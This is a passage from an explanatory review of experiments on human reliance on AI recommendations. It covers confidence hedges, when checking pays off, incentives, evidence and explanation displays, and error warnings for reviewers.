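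First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. People without AI had the highest share of correct answers, at 74.2%. The next table gives the estimated share of correct final answers separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
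|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They could still help because the AI was right only half the time, and people who could search the web did better without the AI. Hedges also seem to have prompted people to check answers with a search, which can reveal errors. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

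The first-person group also caught 43.6% of the wrong answers that came without a hedge, compared with 33.0% among people whose AI never hedged. The hedges may therefore have worked partly as a warning about the whole system, and this group was less willing to use it in future. These explanations are tentative because the breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory.

Random hedging would probably lower accuracy if the AI were better. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, hedging at random would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For hedging to help with a more accurate AI, the hedges would have to fall mostly on its errors.

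### What reaches the reader

The probabilities a language model assigns to its answers often indicate its reliability better than its wording does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap using those probabilities, which users normally don't see. In the first of two experiments (301 participants in total), people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

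| Model | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, they greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made participants more confident in the models' answers without helping them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Across the three models, participants' confidence rose with each increase in length, but their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences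 may encourage long, convincing explanations because people prefer them.

The second experiment also varied the model's stated confidence between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which this wording matched the model's probability. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help participants find a better one. The medical participants could search for one, which may be why even random hedges helped them.

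Matching confidence words to probabilities is difficult. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' verbal confidence is often too high and partly imitates language in their training data. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the numerical meanings that people give to 115 expressions, such as 50% for "tossup", and used them to convert the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into confidence scores. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. The models also tended to use words like "possible" when they were more certain than a person using the same word would be, so a reader could doubt them too much.

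Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should reflect how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. This is a more modest goal than detecting errors, because it depends only on the model's consistency. Readers could still be misled by errors the model repeats, since those would sound confident.

### A 2026 test

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared several ways of displaying uncertainty in a chatbot's answers. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, which was right on four. Showing a single score for the whole answer did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI (65.7%, against 67.4% with no score) or how often they answered correctly (61.7%, against 65.7%).

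More detailed displays didn't improve accuracy either. Shading individual words by their uncertainty raised agreement to 73.0%, with increases on both right and wrong answers. A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning made people check less: they clicked on a source link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any score. Some participants may have taken the diagram to mean that the answers had already been checked.

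Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models' confidence scores are often too high, which may be why the displays didn't help. For the single score, they asked the model to rate its own uncertainty. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the results don't isolate the effect of detail. No published experiment seems to have tested confidence displays with the strongest models of late 2026. Those models make fewer errors. Unless their scores are also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, a larger share of their low-confidence answers will be right, and users may learn to ignore the warnings.

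## The reviewer's effort, self-confidence and incentives

Reviewers who ignore warnings may be making a sensible choice, because checking a recommendation takes time and attention. If a system is usually right, most checks only confirm its answer. A reviewer who wants to spend effort where it pays should check a recommendation when:

Chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

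Suppose a check takes time worth 60 cents and catches half of the system's errors, and each error caught saves $10. If the system is 75% accurate, a check is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × $10 = $1.25 on average, so the reviewer should make it. The check breaks even at 88% accuracy.

| System's accuracy | Expected gain from a check | Worth checking? | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1.25 | Yes | 87.5% |
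| 85% | $0.75 | Yes | 92.5% |
| 90% | $0.50 | No | 90% |
| 95% | $0.25 | No | 95% |

Improving the system from 85% to 90% accuracy lowers the final accuracy, because the reviewer stops checking. A reviewer who bears all the costs is still better off, since the cost per case falls from $1.35 for checking and the remaining errors to $1.00 for errors alone. But the reviewer acts on the accuracy they believe the system has. If they have read that it is 95% accurate when it is actually 75% accurate, they will skip checks worth $1.25 each.

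The reviewer may also bear only part of the loss. If an error costs the employer $10 and the reviewer $2, checking even the 75% accurate system is worth only 25 cents to the reviewer, who won't do it without some other motive.

The inequality leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose the reviewer also overrides 5% of the right recommendations they check, losing the same $10 each time. Checking the 85% accurate system then adds a net of only 3.25 right answers per 100 cases, so each check is worth about 33 cents, which is less than it costs.

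Self-confidence matters because reviewers have to guess how likely they are to catch an error. The physicians who lost confidence in themselves as the heart-sound AI got worse would have expected checking to help less, just when it was most useful.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models the same idea formally. A recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and can make an effort to learn the truth for certain, which is worthwhile only if the signal leaves enough doubt. The recruiter is always right if the AI is useless, because they always make the effort, or if it is perfect, because they don't need to. Errors occur only at accuracy levels between these extremes, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. The model also implies that people who underestimate the AI decide more accurately, but only because it assumes that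 effort always reveals the truth.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so each candidate's mathematics score was known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without AI. The others used an AI and were accurately told that it was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. After twelve practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 more without feedback. The table shows the results for those 32 applications, adjusted for the recruiters' backgrounds and excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

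| Recruiter's AI | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Score including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters given an 85% accurate AI judged less accurately than those given a 75% accurate one. This conclusion rests on a score that counts both whether each decision was correct and how confident the recruiter was in it. The difference in that score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

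The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about eleven seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one, although they didn't open significantly more sections of it. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the worse AI seems to have slowed people down, and there is little sign that the better one reduced their effort. The effort of checking doesn't explain the slowdown, since a recruiter with no AI has at least as much reason to read carefully. People may have needed the extra time to reconcile a doubtful recommendation with their own view.

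The averages also imply, roughly, that recruiters overrode half of the 85% accurate AI's errors and a fifth of its right answers. For the 75% accurate AI, they imply that recruiters overrode 95% of the errors and 31% of the right answers. Such a large improvement in telling right recommendations from wrong ones is hard to believe, because recruiters were right only 72% of the time unaided. Small inaccuracies in the adjusted follow rates could account for much of it.

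Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done far better by accepting everything it recommended. On this reading, they relied on it too little. Their overrides lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while overrides by recruiters with the 75% accurate AI had little net effect. Collins also notes that the AIs were described in different words as well as with different accuracy figures. The better AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the worse one to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The experiment therefore can't show whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figure or to the words around it, and Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

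### Giving up "I don't know"

In many jobs a reviewer can also decline to decide and pass the case to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how an available AI answer affects that choice. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and allowed them to leave any question unanswered. They picked questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong, and let some participants see its answers.

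In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the groups that earned nothing for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI raised the average rating from 30 to 76 out of 100 among participants who earned nothing for accuracy.

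In three of the experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Answering therefore made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Each cell in the table gives the figure without payment, then with it.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
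|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder at every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminder, and AI answer always on screen | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Payment restored only a little of people's willingness to decline questions. It improved accuracy more, closing about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI in the two experiments with reminders. One reason is that people consulted the AI less when a mistake could cost them money. In the first experiment with reminders, they asked for its answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Even so, paid participants with AI in that experiment got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without AI. Both groups would have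 done better to decline every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in refusals can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But under the published procedure, participants weren't told this. Someone who assumes an AI is right 80% of the time should answer rather than decline, and can expect to earn 6 cents by doing so. Participants' mistake was in what they assumed about the AI, and they had no accuracy figure or feedback to correct it.

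Because of the choice of questions, the accuracy figures also show only what happens when an AI is wrong, not how often using AI leads people to wrong answers. When the researchers tried three stronger models in July 2026, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. With such a model, the same readiness to answer might have raised accuracy. The experiments do show that people gave up their own correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, because accuracy could not otherwise have fallen so far below that of people without AI.

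### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles that people can work out for themselves, taken from a test in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10.

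In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot argue for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

These percentages overstate the chatbot's influence because some participants who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it unaided. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and participants didn't record an answer before consulting it. The percentages also leave out everyone who didn't open the chatbot, so they may not apply to reviewers who see a recommendation whether they want one or not.

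A comparison with people who worked alone, who solved 45.8% of the puzzles, gives a better estimate. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on people who had access but didn't open it, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong.

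Access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%. People lose less from bad advice on a puzzle they would probably have got wrong anyway. Marcoccia and colleagues found a large loss in accuracy and Shaw and Nave found a small net gain, partly because Marcoccia's team chose questions the AI almost always got wrong, while Shaw and Nave made it wrong half the time. We can't predict from either result how AI would affect accuracy in a job where it is right 90% of the time.

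In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. According to the inequality, people should accept more wrong answers when checking is harder. Participants who worked alone were less accurate under time pressure (33% instead of 47%), but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). This is weak evidence against the inequality, because the time limit also made it harder to consult the chatbot and enter an answer.

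### When payment helps

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without the rewards or feedback. They also followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6% in the other group. The combination therefore made people better at telling right advice from wrong, not just warier. But everyone who could earn the rewards also received feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of learning that the chatbot was often wrong.

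Payment can improve a decision only if more effort would change the answer. People can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, and those who had pay and feedback did better even without the chatbot (64% compared with 42%). Thinking harder can't reveal the colour of a turtle in a film someone hasn't seen, so in the film experiments with reminders, payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI. It helped those with AI by making them less willing to use a bad source. The same reasoning may explain why small bonuses had no detectable effect in the speed-dating experiment, where extra thought could reveal only a limited amount about a stranger's preferences.

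Many experiments give people no financial reason to check the algorithm's recommendations. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, using a literature search that ended in 2023. Of the 88 papers that described participants' pay, 41 mentioned only a flat payment. Flat pay may explain some of the careless acceptance in such studies, and a professional with a reputation to protect might check more.

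### Confidence and trust as guides to checking

An AI's wrong answer can still make reviewers feel sure, so those who check only when they feel unsure may miss the error. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. An answer given with ten points more confidence had 22% higher odds of being right, but participants were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

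General attitudes to AI also predicted who would miss its errors. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. These findings are correlational, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them catch more errors. Someone with low trust could also reject more of the AI's right answers, which would lead to more mistakes if the AI were more accurate.

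### Being seen to follow an AI

Reviewers may also worry that accepting every recommendation makes them look lazy or unnecessary, even when accepting is the best policy. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested this with 220 people who sorted fifty blurred images into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI with a stated accuracy of 85%, and could then change their answer. A right answer in one randomly chosen round earned them $5.

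Everyone then had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won. Half the participants knew from the start that the researcher would also tell them on the call how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant. The researcher had no further power over them, and their use of the AI didn't affect their pay.

The prospect of this conversation lowered the switch fraction from 79% to about 72% and final accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. People lost about six right answers for every ten recommendations they turned down because of the coming review. They spent no more time on their decisions, so they don't seem to have been checking more carefully. They were right only 47% of the time before seeing the recommendation, so under the switching rule they should have adopted the AI's answer in every disagreement.

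In a questionnaire before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected the review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 others. In an exploratory analysis, the effect came almost entirely from participants who weren't white, but the groups were small and the finding needs to be replicated.

If a two-minute call changes behaviour this much, low self-confidence can't be the whole explanation for underreliance or overreliance. People used the AI less when the researcher planned to comment on how often they used it, not whether they used it well. Where managers have invested heavily in a tool, the same wish to look good could lead reviewers to use the tool more.

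### When someone else bears the loss

A reviewer may have little reason to correct an error that harms a third party. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a European Commission study in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicant had done on the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

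Each professional made twelve choices, either alone or with one of two AIs. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The instructions explained this and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very much. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, although the study had no human adviser for comparison.

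Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with either AI as without one.

The professionals may have cared about discrimination even though they relied equally on the two AIs. In the researchers' tests, the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% versus 85%), and the professionals earned more when their applicant performed well. Some may have disliked how the generic AI worked but still expected it to pick better applicants. Correcting the discrimination could then have meant earning less to spare a stranger a loss.

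In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge company guidelines to act on their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they rarely learn whether their decisions or the AI's recommendations turn out to be right.

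## What to show the reviewer

Reviewers will check more recommendations if checking takes less effort or is more likely to reveal an error. A system can help with both by showing, for example, the evidence behind its answer or a second possible answer. But this information can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine displays at Google DeepMind. They asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Everyone could search the web, and most also had help from an AI fact-checker. This system splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each part.

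The study compared the displays on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of them, and workers without help were right on 69%. Under the switching rule, workers who knew nothing else about a sentence should have ignored the verdict. About 70 people took part in each version.

Only one display significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. It showed search results and selected quotations but hid the reasoning and the verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw this display were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% for people without help.

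Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. If it did not change at all, the gain of about 15 points on sentences the AI got right must have been offset by a loss of more than 20 points on sentences it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a better AI, the full display would produce higher accuracy than quotations alone once the AI was right about 80% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

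A verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also did harm when it was wrong. A verdict alone helped when it was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, but it did not raise overall accuracy. The researchers also tried a "debate", in which the AI argued for both verdicts. This made no detectable difference in either case, perhaps because it was twice as long as any other display and people ignored it.

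Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations may be accurate and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Hiding the AI's verdict also makes workers reach their own. A ready-made answer may stop people thinking too soon, as Marcoccia and colleagues suggest happened with their film questions. Advice that conflicts with a person's hunch normally lowers their confidence, but it raised confidence on the film questions. Selecting the quotations also seems to matter, since search results alone had no detectable effect.

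Evidence suits fact-checking because a quotation can settle whether a claim is true. An equivalent would be harder to find for the physicians who classified heart sounds.

The overall gain is not certain. Even if none of the nine displays worked, at least one would reach the same level of significance by chance in roughly one experiment in five. The published accuracies for right and wrong verdicts also imply that unaided workers averaged about 67%, not 69%. In a repeat with 264 workers, people who saw the quotations were right 75% of the time, which supports the finding. But the repeat had no unaided group, and some of the workers had practised in earlier rounds.

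A display that helps new staff may become useless or harmful after a few months of practice. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool judged 83% of all sentences correctly, up from 75% in the first round. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence significantly lowered it.

Explanations can also draw attention away from evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers claims to assess, along with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open. In a trial run, people became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI. So instead of asking whether the claim was true, the researchers asked people whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research.

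Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who also saw a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved decisions. Putting them on the same screen probably helped, because people in an earlier experiment, which Warren and colleagues mention, opened links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

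### Two answers instead of one

A system can also show more than one possible answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini give its two most likely answers to each question and briefly explain both. The tasks ranged from reading long passages to spotting deception, and the researchers again chose the questions on which the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

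Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI's leading answer was right, and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The second gain was not significant. There were only 122 questions, so these gains are equivalent to about eight more correct answers on the 46 questions the AI got right and four more on the 76 it got wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance, but some difference would appear even if everyone used the answers sensibly. The correct answer is always on the screen when the leading answer is right, whereas when the leading answer is wrong, the correct one appears only if the AI ranked it second. Accuracy on these questions also rose slightly, so the display did no measurable harm on average.

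People still seemed to use the second suggestion poorly. In a qualitative analysis, the researchers found that participants favoured the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. Showing the two suggestions in random order might reduce the preference for the first, but the researchers didn't test this.

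They also tried breaking questions into smaller ones and asking people mainly about the parts where the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the reading passages but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. It made no difference to spotting deception, because the AI's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. Each result comes from a few dozen questions at most.

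### When an explanation protects an error

An explanation could help people catch an error by showing where the AI went wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this with 218 people who rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score before giving their own. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

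Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One applicant was fluent in English and had an above-average grade, but the chart showed both lowering the score. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen the mistake.

People who saw the charts corrected the inaccurate scores less than those who saw only the scores. The charts made no clear difference to how closely people followed accurate scores. Seeing the charts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved away from the inaccurate scores. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected explanations to help people notice the errors, but they found the opposite in an exploratory analysis.

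The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, raising their average rating from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. They didn't raise reported trust or make the inaccurate scores seem less surprising. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy, or may be satisfied with feeling that they understand it. People may then see that a score looks odd but correct it less because there seems to be a reason for it.

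Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, draw a similar distinction in a review of 18 studies. Sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. This could reconcile the hiring result with the earlier finding that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader can notice a contradiction just by reading the explanation, but has to compare the chart with the CV to find the error in the hiring study.

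The hiring experiment used only one kind of explanation and only scores that were far too low. It took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and a fluent written explanation might be more persuasive than a bar chart.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to add. They may also have to prevent lasting harm, because people can learn an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The rule was simple. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive. An AI gave the right answer for most samples but was always wrong about one mix of colours. People repeated its mistake, and kept making it after the researchers switched the AI off.

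*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments that tested whether warnings would prevent this. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, again always for the same mix of colours. Participants then classified more samples without it. In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither statement. The other two used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix of colours that the AI always got wrong.

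| Experiment | What participants read or used | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

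The warnings made no clear difference on the other samples, where the AI was right and people made very few mistakes anyway. But the task was so easy that people could safely ignore the AI. If they had needed its help, the warnings might also have made them reject good advice.

Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. On average, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. Only the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the stage with the AI. Knowing the error rate may not be enough to stop people from following the AI's errors. The group given no figure followed them most often, yet estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%.

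The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. The third experiment used the same message with new participants, and there it did not clearly reduce errors while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, participants who had read the warning no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while those who hadn't read it still did. But the two groups who had used the AI didn't differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning caused the recovery.

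None of the warnings significantly reduced one lasting effect of the AI. The last stage included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI tended to classify these the way the AI had misclassified similar samples.

Research on other warnings is also mixed. Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and least consistent effects of the measures they review. In one study they review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. In an experiment with three kinds of task, this helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. This makes sense, because reviewers can use a description of typical failures, unlike a general warning, to decide which recommendations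 to check. In the tissue task, "the AI often misjudges samples with slightly more light cells" would have covered all ten errors.

### Matching the display to the reviewer's trust

If explanations make people accept more recommendations and warnings make them accept fewer, each may be useful at different times. *Adjust for Trust* reports experiments in which laypeople answered science questions and doctors chose diagnoses with an AI's help. After each of thirty cases, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

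The researchers then adapted the display to these ratings. If trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The main measure, total inappropriate reliance, is the sum of underreliance and overreliance in disagreements. Supporting explanations reduced it by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Reasons for doubt reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The often-quoted 38% is therefore the best result from one setting, and it covers only decisions made when trust was low.

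Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constantly showing supporting ones even made the doctors less accurate. People may stop reading an explanation that is always there, or stop trusting explanations after several misleading ones.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, when the display adapted, people with low trust rejected 44% of right answers instead of 65%, and people with high trust accepted 42% of wrong answers instead of 56%. Total inappropriate reliance when trust was low or high dropped from 83.5% to 68.2%. Each version had only 30 participants.

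Extra time may explain part of the benefit. People had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation, and a 10-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The displays can also change people's trust, so comparing moments of low trust in the two versions may mean comparing different kinds of people, despite random assignment.

An employer would also need to know how much each reviewer trusts the system. The researchers tried to estimate this from the interactions, using signals such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's trust ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of very high or low trust. Asking reviewers for a rating after every case would be tedious, and most workplaces can't reveal the right answer straight away.

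High trust may also be justified. If an AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, giving reasons to doubt it whenever trust is high could lead the reviewer to reject good advice. Adapting the display to the gap between the reviewer's trust and the AI's accuracy would make more sense, but the researchers left that for future work.

### The displays compared

The next table summarises the effects of each display. The first five rows compare the display with no AI help, and the other rows compare it with the same AI without the extra information, so effect sizes are not directly comparable between the two groups of rows.

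| Display | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations, no verdict | 79% correct instead of 71% | No clear change | Jain and colleagues |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct instead of 71% | Less accurate | Jain and colleagues |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change | Jain and colleagues |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | Jain and colleagues |
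| Two leading answers | 17.4 points more accurate | No clear change (+5.3 points) | Xu and colleagues |
| Bar chart explaining a score | No clear change | Errors corrected less | Hunsicker and colleagues |
| "20% wrong" | No clear change, on an easy task | 13% errors instead of 29% | Vicente and Matute |
| General warning | No clear change, on an easy task | Fewer errors in one experiment, no clear change in another | Vicente and Matute |
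| Explanations adapted to trust (Llama 3.1) | At low trust, 44% rejected instead of 65% | At high trust, 42% accepted instead of 56% | *Adjust for Trust* |

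## How to organise the review

Besides choosing what to show reviewers, an employer has to decide whether they give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, how far they may change it, which cases they review and who checks their decisions. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but most ideas for supervising AI agents are still proposals.

### Answering first

Once people have seen an answer, their own judgement tends to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who reads the AI's "no bleeding" before opening a scan may look less carefully for a bleed. The best-known form of cognitive forcing is to have the radiologist record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The radiologist then examines the scan without the AI's answer in mind, and any disagreement between the two is obvious.

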